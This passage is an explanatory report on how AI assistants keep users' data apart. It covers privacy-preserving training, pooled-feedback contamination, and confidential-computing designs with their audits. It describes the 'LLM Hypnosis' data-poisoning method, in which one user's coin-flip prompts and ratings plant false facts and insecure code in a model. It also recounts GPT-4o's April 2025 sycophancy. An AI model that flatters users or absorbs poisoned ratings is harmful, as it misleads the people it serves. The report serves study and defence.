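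A company can instead apply the protection when it first trains the model. Google did this with VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that the model is still less capable than those trained without the protection. The guarantee covers only the original training data. After Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma in the ordinary way, it revealed 45.8 per cent of the new details with 50 repetitions.

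### Removing duplicates and personal details

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, takes few resources and adds no noise. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) suggests how much it could help. The researchers tried to extract Enron email addresses from models whose large training collection included the emails. They recovered 3 of 1,806 addresses that appeared once and 1,191 of 4,422 that appeared at least 50 times. Addresses that appeared 14 times or more made up a fifth of the total but 83 per cent of those recovered.

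However, an address can recur in messages that otherwise differ, for example in an email signature. A program that deletes only identical messages would leave all of these. It would also have to search for repeated details, and could then keep only a few messages containing each one. Even then, a model could memorise a detail that appears only once, as may have happened with many of the Enron phone numbers.

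The company can also use a program to replace names, addresses and numbers with labels such as "[phone]". The model can't learn details that the program replaces everywhere, but programs miss some. Scatter Lab published 1,431 KakaoTalk messages with its models on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Commission treated the messages as data from which Scatter Lab was supposed to have removed identifying information, but they still contained 22 first names and 34 place names. Park thinks it is very difficult in practice to find all the personal information in free text. Ana's employer might recognise her from the message "I have an interview with a competitor on Thursday", even though it contains no name or number.

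Incomplete removal of personal details can make a model more likely to memorise them. In the experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the model memorised a code most readily when it was missing from the question but present in the answer. If a company's program removes Ana's phone number from her message but misses it in the assistant's reply, the model can no longer copy the number from the message and has to memorise it to predict the reply. The program needs to treat both sides of the conversation alike.

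A model can also be trained afterwards not to reveal personal data. Szep and colleagues showed a model pairs of texts, one with the personal details and one with them masked, and trained it to prefer the masked one. They also tested unlearning, which lowers the probability of chosen details. Both methods usually balanced privacy and accuracy better than differential privacy did, and were easier to train. But differential privacy did best in some tests, reducing one measure of leakage from the hospital reports by more than 60 per cent. It also gives a mathematical guarantee, which the other two methods do not.

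### One adapter for each user

A company can avoid mixing users' data by leaving the shared weights alone and training a separate adapter for each person. In the common method called LoRA, the adapter consists of two thin tables of numbers whose product is added to a large table of weights:

W_Ana = W + B_Ana × A_Ana

W is fixed and shared by all users, and only Ana's chats change A_Ana and B_Ana. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If A_Ana and B_Ana are tables 16 numbers wide, the adapter contains 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8 per cent as many as W.

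As long as Ben's requests use only W and his own adapter, nothing learned by training on Ana's chats can affect his answers. The company can also delete what it learned from Ana by deleting her adapter, whereas removing her influence from a shared model may require retraining it. But the company has to store and load a separate adapter for each user. At 20 megabytes each, adapters for 100 million users would take up 2,000 terabytes. Ben also can't benefit from a correction that Ana made.

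An adapter keeps Ana's data separate, but some of it can still be extracted. The experiments with Enron emails, repeated addresses and hospital reports all recovered details from models trained with LoRA or a close variant, so adapters had learned those details. If the server loads Ana's adapter for Ben by mistake, Ben is using a model trained on her private messages. He may get her phone number if he happens to write something similar to the words that preceded it in those messages. Even if he doesn't, her preferences may change his answers.

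The check that OpenAI added to its cache would not catch this, because newly generated text isn't labelled with an owner. The server has to check that the adapter belongs to the logged-in user before computing anything, and keep the adapters' KV caches separate, as vLLM does.

Sharing an adapter brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. If Ana's whole department trains one, her colleagues can extract what she wrote, and her conventions can affect their results. The same applies if the company combines several users' adapters or also uses Ana's chats to train W. Making the adapter smaller doesn't reliably prevent extraction. When Szep and colleagues made theirs eight times as wide, the total number of names extracted stayed the same, though more of them were distinct.

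### Which assistants learn from conversations

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined 28 policies and related documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It concluded that all six companies train their models on users' messages to their chatbots and the replies. Some policies say only that the company "may" do so, which the study counts as doing so unless the company explicitly rules it out. The training data can include personal content from photos and posts as well as chats.

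Anthropic had been the exception. Until September 2025, its policy allowed training on a user's chats only if the user had explicitly agreed. These findings describe the terms at that time, which companies can change, so they may not apply to a particular account today. Anthropic and OpenAI also say they design their training to protect personal data. Anthropic, for instance, trains its models not to repeat personal details they may have picked up, even when a user asks for them.

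Neither the Lee Luda case nor the extraction experiments confirm that a current assistant has revealed one user's chats through training. Luda most likely replayed stored sentences, and the experiments used small open models and an attacker who knew the text before each secret. The experiments show that such a leak is possible in principle, but large assistants differ from the tested models in size, data and filters.

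Outsiders can't easily test for such a leak. A user can put a canary in a chat and ask a later model to complete it, but a wrong answer means little if the company never trained on that chat.

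## Pooled feedback: how some users' ratings change everyone's model

A thumbs-up contains much less private information than a conversation, so training on ratings is less likely to leak what somebody wrote. The main risk is contamination. A company usually trains one model on all its users' ratings, so if Ana and many others reward a certain kind of answer, Ben gets more of it too.

### From many ratings to one score

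*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how to train a model on the "love" reactions that users of a live service gave to its answers. The developers label an answer 1 if the user reacted with love and 0 if not, then train a reward model to estimate the probability that an answer will get this reaction.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla get nearly identical answers, and only Ana and Ben react with love. The reward model has no information about who is asking, so its best estimate of the chance that such an answer gets a love reaction is 2/3, even when the next person to get it is Carla. Her lack of a reaction counts as 0, which may mean that she disliked the answer or just that she never presses the button.

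Next, the assistant writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training changes the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The love score is one of three in this system, alongside helpfulness and safety. Other methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) and KTO, need no reward model. DPO trains the assistant on pairs of answers in which somebody preferred one to the other, and KTO uses single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. All of these methods use ratings to change weights that every user shares.

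The change can reach other users quickly. Cursor describes a process that turns billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals, adjusts all of its model's weights, and produces a new version every five hours.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

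OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Together, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

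A small example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the total score of an answer is its main score plus *w* times its score from user ratings. All the numbers are invented:

| Answer | Main score | User-rating score | Total if *w* = 0.2 | Total if *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.14 |

Nobody's opinion of either answer has changed between the last two columns, but with the larger weight, training favours flattery.

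OpenAI did not catch the problem in its usual pre-launch checks. It had no specific test for sycophancy, and the results of its general tests looked good. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were likely to share the bias of the new training signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

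About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and even those who had never rated an answer could get the flattering model. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

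Restoring the old weights presumably also removed whatever was good in the update. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good, and to place more emphasis on long-term satisfaction.

How much the ratings contributed to the problem remains uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes a comparison with an otherwise identical update trained without the ratings.

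### LLM Hypnosis: ratings from a single attacker

GPT-4o's sycophancy did not require anyone to act in bad faith. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines what a malicious user could do with only prompts and ratings.

In one test, the attacker tries to make the model treat an invented animal called a wag as real. The attacker asks it to flip a coin and, depending on the result, reply either that wags live in the African jungle or that no such species exists. The attacker gives the false reply a thumbs-up whenever it appears. The coin flip matters because training changes little if the model already gives the false answer every time, and the attacker has nothing to reward if it never does. In a stronger version, the attacker adds "What is a Wag?" to the prompt, so that training links the false answer to the question other people might ask.

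The researchers mainly used Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B. They trained it with KTO on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the simulated attacker. They then tested it without the coin-flip instruction:

| False or harmful content | Chosen from two options | Written in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 51% (coin flip only), 65% (with the question) | The model kept its earlier answers |
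| False financial news | 81% | The model kept its earlier answers |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about invented things 5 per cent of the time and the false news 34 per cent of the time. Guessing between two options would give 50 per cent, so the coin flip alone only made the model unsure whether wags exist. The false news had a larger effect. With only 100 of the attacker's ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose it 73 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of malicious ratings, not their share. They suggest that ordinary ratings concern other subjects, so they do little to cancel malicious ratings that consistently favour the same claim.

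The results for open answers are less alarming, apart from the insecure code. The model did not start telling people about wags even when the attacker supplied 2,000 of 5,000 ratings. With 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, it gave false answers 16 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that strengthening a habit the model already has, such as writing sloppy code, is easier than teaching it a new fact.

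The attack was also much weaker with DPO. Hillel and colleagues report figures of only 11 per cent for questions with two options and 5 per cent for open answers, though they describe the effect as comparable.

The researchers assembled the attacker's ratings themselves rather than testing a live service, where the company might notice an account that asks for 200 coin flips. They used GPT-5 only to check that a stronger model would follow the coin-flip prompt, and GPT-5 gave the false answer 43 per cent of the time. An attacker who adds false preferences may also need a large number of them, according to a proof by Nika and colleagues cited in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). Small models can clearly absorb false content from a few hundred ratings, but it is unknown whether one user could cause this in a current commercial assistant.

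### Honest ratings and the Borda count

Even when all the ratings are honest, a pooled model can also give most people an answer that isn't their favourite. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows which answer the model ranks highest when a company trains it on comparisons without recording who made them.

The usual method gives each answer *a* a score *u*(*a*) and assumes that

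P(*a* preferred to *b*) = e^{*u*(*a*)} / (e^{*u*(*a*)} + e^{*u*(*b*)})

Training looks for the scores that best fit the comparisons. If it compares all pairs equally often and can give each answer any score, the best fit satisfies, for every answer *a*,

sum over *b* of P(*a* preferred to *b*) = sum over *b* of *p*(*a*, *b*)

where *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of people who actually chose *a* over *b*. The right-hand side is the answer's Borda count, named after an old voting rule. The left-hand side is larger for answers with higher scores, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their Borda counts.

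Suppose 60 per cent of users rank three answers *x*, *y*, *z* and the other 40 per cent rank them *y*, *z*, *x*:

| Answer | Share preferring it to *x* | To *y* | To *z* | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| *y* | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| *z* | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the average instead of the sum, which gives the same order. A majority prefers *x* to both of the others, but *y* has the highest count, so everyone gets *y*. The best-fitting scores for these comparisons are about 1.55 for *y*, 1.24 for *x* and 0 for *z*. The reward model therefore predicts that 58 per cent of people would choose *y* over *x*, although 60 per cent chose *x*.

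This outcome may be acceptable, since *y* gives 40 per cent of users their first choice and the rest their second, whereas *x* would give 40 per cent their last choice. But the result depends on including *z*, which almost nobody would defend as the answer for everyone. If the company had compared only *x* and *y*, *x* would have won. The selection of answers that users rate can therefore decide what everyone gets.

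People can also gain from this rule by lying about their preferences. If more than a third of the people who favour *x* pretend to prefer *z* to *y*, the count for *y* falls below 1.2 and *x* wins.

Comparisons also fail to show how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly from wealthy families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80 per cent of users each lose 1 point of benefit from reading about it and 20 per cent gain 10. The average effect of mentioning the grant is then

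0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

which is positive, although four in five comparisons go against it. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

One proposed reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range signals disagreement to the developer. In a test that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, the share of the variation in scores explained by the answers fell from at least 77 per cent to 53 per cent, which correctly indicated that something was missing from the data.

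The Borda result applies to comparisons between answers. The ratings added to GPT-4o's training were votes on single answers, so the result does not directly explain that episode.

### Limiting one user's influence

A simple defence against an attacker with one account is to give every account the same total weight, however many ratings it submits. In the wag experiment, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 ratings, or 10 per cent. If the other 1,800 came from 1,800 people with one account each, this defence would reduce the attacker's share to 1 in 1,801. But an attacker who spread the 200 ratings across 200 accounts would still have a 10 per cent share.

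A company can also combine the ratings in a way that ignores exaggeration, such as by taking the median, or middle value. Suppose five users want the model's friendliness set at −1, 0, 0, 1 and 2, but the last one claims to want 100. The average rises from 0.4 to 20, while the median stays at 0.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this idea to reward models. They show that a single dishonest rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that matters to nobody. Their own method estimates each person's preferences separately and takes the median. Raters then gain little by lying, and they gain less as each person rates more answers. The method works only under certain mathematical assumptions about which behaviours the model can learn, and the company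 has to know who gave each rating. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that users may be unlabelled and give only one comparison each, which is too little to estimate separate preferences even for groups.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a method that completely removes the incentive to lie for *k* raters gives them, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the total benefit of the best possible model. Using the median ignores one liar's extreme claim, but it also ignores the genuine needs of a minority. In the example of the student grant, the median user loses 1 point, so the chatbot would stop mentioning the grant.

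Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose a way to protect such minorities. They calculate how much each person or group would gain or lose from every behaviour the model could have, then choose the behaviour with the greatest total benefit that harms nobody by more than a fixed amount. The method assumes that the company already knows everyone's preferences and that these follow a simple linear formula. The limit on harm does not by itself stop people from lying about their preferences, so Wojtowicz and colleagues also examine other rules, including one that picks a participant at random and follows that person's wishes.

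*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* presents a defense for training when a limited number of preferences have been reversed. That threat differs somewhat from the wag attack, in which the attacker also invents the prompts.

### Hiding how someone voted

A rating can itself be sensitive, for example if it shows which of two answers about abortion Ana preferred. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that hides such choices.

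Their method, PrivDPO, relies on a property of DPO. If Ana had preferred the other answer, her rating would have pushed the model's weights along the same line in the opposite direction. The program therefore has to disguise only one number, the strength of the push, instead of adding noise to billions of weights. It replaces a push of strength *s* with

*s* + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)

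*s* − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise

As in other forms of differential privacy, a smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 1 and *s* = 0.5, the push has a 73 per cent chance of becoming 1.08 and a 27 per cent chance of becoming −1.08. If Ana had made the opposite choice, these probabilities would swap, so nobody who sees the push can be sure how she voted. The average push is still 0.5, so the errors tend to cancel out over many ratings.

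The table shows how often the trained models favoured the answer that people had preferred:

| Model | No protection | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 62.5% | 59.8% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.8% | 63.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 66.2% | 64.9% | 61.1% |

The loss is small at ε = 1 but substantial at ε = 0.5, given that guessing would score 50 per cent. The usual method of adding noise to all the weights reached only 55 per cent on the Qwen model, even with the much weaker protection of ε = 16, and took six times as long as ordinary DPO. Jiang and colleagues also used PrivDPO on models with up to 32 billion weights.

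PrivDPO assumes that the prompt and the answers are public, which is rarely true of a private chat. It also protects each rating separately, so the guarantee weakens if Ana gives many ratings. It doesn't prevent contamination either. Because it leaves the average effect of a rating unchanged, 200 malicious ratings would on average move the model as far as they would without the protection.

User-level differential privacy would address the last two problems together, since it limits the effect of everything one person contributes. A simple approach is to reverse some ratings at random, but Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show why this fails for active users. If someone gives *m* ratings, the program may keep each one with a probability of only

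e^{ε/*m*} / (1 + e^{ε/*m*})

With ε = 1 and 100 ratings, this is 50.25 per cent, so the ratings are almost pure noise. Zhang and colleagues instead average each user's gradients before adding noise, as Chua and colleagues did with emails, and also remove outliers. More ratings per user then improve the estimate instead of worsening it. But removing outliers could also discard feedback from people with unusual but honest tastes.

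### A separate reward model for each user

If users want different things, the company could give each of them a personal reward model. Few people rate enough answers to train one from scratch, so most designs share some parts across users. *LoRe* (2025) learns a set of basic scores from many users' ratings and then finds each user's mixture of them. For a new user, it keeps the basic scores fixed and estimates only the mixture.

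Suppose there are two basic scores, one for brevity and one for warmth. Ana's mixture is 90 per cent brevity and 10 per cent warmth, and Ben's is 20 per cent brevity and 80 per cent warmth. A short, cool answer that gets 1 for brevity and 0 for warmth scores 0.9 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben, so the service can now choose different answers for them.

The shared part still passes preferences between users. If most people who rewarded short answers also liked bullet points, the score for brevity rewards both, and Ben's short answers arrive as lists even if he dislikes lists. He can give that score less weight, but he can't separate brevity from bullet points unless another basic score does. Malicious ratings could distort a basic score in the same way.

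Other designs divide the model similarly. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) recommends many shared weights and few personal ones. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025), the change made to the reward model for user *i* is

B × W_i

where B is the same for everyone and W_i belongs to one user. This resembles a personal adapter, but half of it is common property. If Ana leaves, the company can delete W_Ana, but what it learned from her ratings remains in B.

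Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measured how much the personal part contributes. They split each user's mixture into a population average and a personal deviation, then set all the deviations to zero. On ratings from 200 users, who typically rated about 225 pairs each, this changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The full model predicted 67 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 64 per cent for the reward model they had started from, and the entire gain came from the shared part. For new users, a personal deviation based on five rated pairs made the predictions slightly worse.

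On a second dataset, with 1,029 users, the personal part again gave no reliable benefit. These results show that a reward model labeled as Ben's may consist almost entirely of other people's preferences. They do not show that people's tastes are all alike. The researchers' method found strong artificial preferences planted in the data, but it could have missed real ones that were weaker or took another form, and they tested only one underlying model.

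Eldagla and colleagues also found that LoRe's published accuracy was too high because of an error in preparing the data. The code had put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected answers, so the model could recognise them without learning anything about users' preferences. Correcting the error lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98 per cent to about 59.

### A failure of isolation or the purpose of feedback

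There is a strong case for calling pooled feedback normal. People press the thumbs-down button partly to improve the assistant, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If Ana's corrections never changed the model Ben uses, he would keep getting the same wrong answers.

The opposing view is that agreeing to correct mistakes is different from agreeing to set other people's tastes. Carla may never have rated anything, yet her assistant becomes more flattering because other people enjoyed flattery. She can't see whose ratings caused this, and no one can delete the cause the way they could delete a shared memory entry. In its first account, OpenAI acknowledged that "a single default can't capture every preference" and promised users a choice of personalities.

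An isolation failure has to break the service's own rules, so ordinary pooling doesn't count if the company has told users about it. The GPT-4o update probably wasn't an isolation failure either, because OpenAI chose to train on the ratings. The model's sycophancy conflicted with OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour, but that is a fault in how the model behaves, not in the separation of users. If an attacker used ratings to make a commercial assistant spread false news, that would be an isolation failure under almost any rules. So would training a shared model on ratings that a company had promised to use only for one customer.

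Ratings are hardest to handle when they could reflect either a factual error or a preference. When Ana gives a thumbs-down to an itinerary that says "03/04", the date may be wrong, or she may just want the day first. Only the correction of a wrong date should change the answers Ben gets. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) addresses this by trying to learn from what users write after an answer and to work out the conditions under which each change should apply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) also uses these follow-up messages, both to improve the model for everyone and to adapt it to individuals. If Ana writes "we put the day first in this office", her message shows that the preference applies to her office, which was not clear from her thumbs-down.

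## Private Cloud Compute and user-held keys: designs that limit what users share

An iPhone handles simple AI tasks itself and sends harder ones, such as summarising an email, to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a cloud system Apple announced in 2024. Most of the leaks described so far happened because a service kept one user's data where another user's request could reach it. PCC deletes each user's data after answering the request, so a later request has much less to reach.

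### From the phone to a verified server

Suppose Ben asks his phone to summarise an email. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone first requests a server. A load balancer, which spreads requests across machines, returns a small group of servers that are probably free. The request doesn't identify Ben to the load balancer, because it carries a single-use token instead of his name and passes through a relay, run by another company, that hides his internet address.

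The phone then checks the servers through attestation. Each server provides a signed measurement, which is a hash of the software it runs, so any change to the software changes the measurement. Apple lists the measurements of its approved software in a public log, and it can't remove an entry without others noticing. The phone encrypts the email only for servers whose measurements appear in the log, so the load balancer and the rest of the data centre can't read the data they pass on.

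The server deletes each request after answering it. If part of a request accidentally reaches the disk, it becomes unreadable at the next restart, because the server replaces the disk's encryption key and keeps no copy of the old one.

Apple's staff cannot access user data on Private Cloud Compute servers, because the servers have no remote login, debugging tools or general logging. The servers can send out only logs and statistics that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance. In an ordinary service, an engineer who backs up a live server during an outage might also copy users' conversations.

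Apple promised to publish the software of every production server within 90 days of adding it to the log, along with some of the source code. Researchers can inspect the programs, but they can't rebuild them from source to confirm that the programs match the code. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open alternative, also objects that Apple both runs the service and vouches for the hardware.

### What deletion prevents

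PCC keeps no conversation history, so a missing identifier can't merge Ana's history with Ben's, as it could in Spring AI. Ben also can't use response times to find out what Ana sent an hour ago, because no cached copy of her prompt remains. PCC uses her text only to answer her, so it isn't used for later training.

Deletion also limits the damage from a break-in. Apple contrasts PCC with services in which every server has the password to the whole database, so an attacker who takes over one server can read everyone's data. An attacker who took over one PCC server could decrypt only the small share of requests that phones had encrypted for that server.

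Users have less protection from each other while a server is working. Apple clears the memory that handles user data only "periodically", in case the software has left something behind. Until then, a bug could in principle expose Ana's leftover text to Ben's request. Attestation doesn't prevent this, because it proves which program is running but not that the program has no bugs. If the approved version mixed up two users' vectors, every phone would still accept it.

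In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that a dedicated process there first reads each request, but requests share the software that runs the model. Apple replaces that software after a short time, which limits how long leftover data can survive but doesn't separate requests that run together.

PCC also covers only the processing of requests. A similar design for ChatGPT would not have protected the billing details exposed in March 2023, because a company needs to keep those details after it has answered a request.

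### Confidential computing at Google and Meta

Google and Meta built their systems on confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data during processing. The processor runs a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, in memory that the rest of the physical machine can't read. The processor also signs a measurement of the software, so a phone can check the software, as it does with PCC.

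Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system for AI features that need more power than a phone has. AMD processors protect the servers that receive requests. The Gemini models run on Google's own chips, on machines without remote login. Google discards the data when the user's session ends. At launch, Google published only hashes of its server programs, so outsiders could see that a program had changed but could not inspect it.

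Meta's system performs tasks such as summarising WhatsApp messages. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), updated in October 2026, the servers that coordinate requests have no access to a database. The phone keeps the conversation and sends it again with every request. Meta also disables KV cache reuse between requests.

Meta encrypts each answer with a key that only the user's devices and the chosen server have. If a gateway swapped Ana's answer with Ben's, neither phone could read what it received. However, when the model needs a web search, it sends up to five short queries in plain text outside the protected system, so any private information in them is no longer protected.

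The main isolation weakness is that each virtual machine serves several users. Meta acknowledges that an attacker who breaks into a virtual machine's software may be able to read other users' messages. The processor encrypts the whole virtual machine's memory with one key, which keeps out administrators but doesn't separate Ana's data from Ben's. A wrong entry in Ben's block table, as in BlockJack, could still expose Ana's vectors. GIFT, the system by Shi and colleagues, gives each user a separate key.

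### What the audits found

Google hired the security company NCC Group to examine its system, and ten consultants spent a total of 100 working days on the review. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, report 11 findings, none rated above medium and none describing a way for one user to read another's data. One finding, about timing, was that Google could work out that a request was Ben's if he were the only person using the system at that moment.

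The auditors did not examine the protected AMD platform, and they relied on Google's assurance that private data never enters its error logs. They concluded that the system protects users well against rogue employees, but that Google as an organisation could still expose users' data. Google runs the central system that determines which software is trusted, and could make it approve a version that copies messages.

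The audit of Meta's system found more serious problems. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. In one, the server loaded a settings file after the measurement, so a malicious employee could have used the file to load a program that copied messages without changing the measurement. In another, an attacker who broke into a server once could have saved its signed report and encryption keys, then used them to impersonate that server indefinitely. Meta now includes a random number from the phone in each report, so an old report no longer works.

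Before launch, Meta fixed 16 issues completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. The serious flaws were mistakes in how Meta had used the hardware protection, and Trail of Bits expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) is an independent study of PCC based on reverse-engineering the software on Apple devices. The researchers could use a token meant for single use two to five times, and they found that the servers skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published code. These flaws affect usage limits and possibly anonymity, but not the separation of users' text. Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the checks.

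Dittmar and colleagues also concluded that PCC's answers don't depend on earlier requests. They sent thousands of test questions over about three months and got the same results when they repeated some. This is good evidence that PCC doesn't routinely carry text from one request to the next, but the tests could easily miss a rare fault like the one at ChatGPT in March 2023.

### Keeping memories under the user's own key

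A server that keeps no user data after answering can still work with persistent memory if that memory can be stored encrypted. Ben's devices create a key and encrypt his notes before uploading them. When he asks about Lisbon, his phone downloads the notes, decrypts them, and sends the relevant ones with his question to a verified server. The server answers and then deletes all data from the exchange, while the stored notes remain encrypted.

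The encryption should also tie each record to its owner's identity. Authenticated encryption makes a record unreadable and adds a tag, which is a number computed from the encrypted record, a secret key and a label such as the owner's user ID. The software opens the record only if it computes the same tag.

Small numbers can illustrate this, though they would offer no real security. After each calculation, keep only the remainder on division by 101. Ana's note contains the date of her interview, the 16th. Her user ID is 12, and her key consists of the number 52 for hiding the note and 7, 3 and 8 for computing the tag. Her phone calculates

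encrypted note = 16 + 52 = 68

tag = 7 × 68 + 3 × 12 + 8 = 520, which leaves 15

The service stores 68 and 15. Suppose a cache later delivers this record to Ben, whose ID is 47 and whose numbers for computing the tag are 4, 9 and 20:

| Key and ID used | Calculation | Tag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's key, Ana's ID | 7 × 68 + 3 × 12 + 8 = 520 | 15 | Opens: 68 − 52 = 16 |
| Ben's key, Ben's ID | 4 × 68 + 9 × 47 + 20 = 715 | 8 | Rejected |
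| Ana's key, Ben's ID | 7 × 68 + 3 × 47 + 8 = 625 | 19 | Rejected |

Ben's phone rejects the record and can request the right one. Ben learns that something went wrong and perhaps the length of Ana's note, but not its contents.

The last row matters if phones send their keys to the server so that it can decrypt large memories. The server may then hold Ana's and Ben's keys at the same time, and a bug could make it use Ana's key while answering Ben. Decrypting Ana's record would still fail because the server computes the tag with the ID from Ben's session. That ID can be random, so the server doesn't need to know Ben's name.

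In this example, a wrong record would pass the check by chance about once in 101 attempts. A typical real tag has 128 bits, so an accidental pass is about as unlikely as guessing a 128-bit canary. AMD's memory encryption similarly includes each block's physical address, so a block copied to another place doesn't decrypt correctly.

User-held keys make notes harder to search, use, recover and share. The storage service can't search encrypted notes by meaning, so the phone or a verified server has to do it. For 10,000 notes, each represented by 768 four-byte numbers, the index takes up about 31 megabytes, which a phone can handle. The assistant can't use the notes while all of a user's devices are off, and a user who loses every copy of the key loses the memories too. A team that wants to share notes needs a shared key and has to replace it when somebody leaves.

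Encryption also can't fix data saved under the wrong user. If the assistant saves the amount of Ana's loan as Ben's note, Ben's phone encrypts it with his key and later decrypts it without an error.

### The cost compared with separate databases and servers

*OpenPcc* measured the overhead of such protection on hardware that anyone can buy. With a Llama model on an NVIDIA H100, OpenPcc's checks and encryption added less than 10 per cent to the GPU's computing time for a request. Verifying the server added a few milliseconds per request when the system reused a recent verification result. These figures exclude any slowdown from the protected hardware itself, so the total overhead is higher.

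Homomorphic encryption would let a server compute an answer without decrypting the question. But according to *OpenPcc*, one such system produces about 0.2 tokens per second. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take about 25 minutes.

Deleting the KV cache after each request also costs computing time. Suppose a conversation has ten requests, each of which adds 500 tokens to the history. A server that keeps the cache processes 5,000 tokens in total. One that starts again each time processes

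500 + 1,000 + … + 5,000 = 27,500 tokens

or 5.5 times as many. A separate cache salt for each user would avoid most of this work and still keep users apart, but the service would have to retain their data between requests.

Instead of building a system like Private Cloud Compute, a company can give each customer a separate database. This is much simpler, but the customers' requests still run on the same GPU. Giving each customer a separate server also prevents GPU sharing, but whether that is affordable depends on the customer's size.

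The GPU from the earlier example produces 143 tokens a second for one request and 4,600 for a batch of 32. If Ana uses 10,000 tokens a day, her own GPU would work for 70 seconds and be idle for the rest of the day. A speaker at the 2025 AI Engineer conference called a dedicated H100 for every phone "extravagant". If a company's 5,000 employees each use as much as Ana within the same eight hours, they need about 38 per cent of the GPU's capacity, so a separate server is reasonable for the company.

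The table compares the designs when something goes wrong between two customers:

| Fault | Separate database | Separate database and server | Deletion after each answer, with notes under the user's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search lacks the owner filter | No leak | No leak | Only unreadable notes |
| A batch mixes up two requests | Leak | No leak | Leak |
| An engineer copies a live server's data | Leak | Leak | No readable data |
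| The service opens the wrong customer's database | Leak | Leak | Only unreadable notes |

Giving each employer its own server also does not protect employees' data from their colleagues. If Ana's employer has its own server but its application uses the same conversation identifier for everybody, her colleague Ben can still receive her messages about the interview.

A large customer can combine the approaches by renting a confidential virtual machine that no other customer uses. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, so the customer's data is isolated from both other customers and the operator. The customer pays for any idle time.
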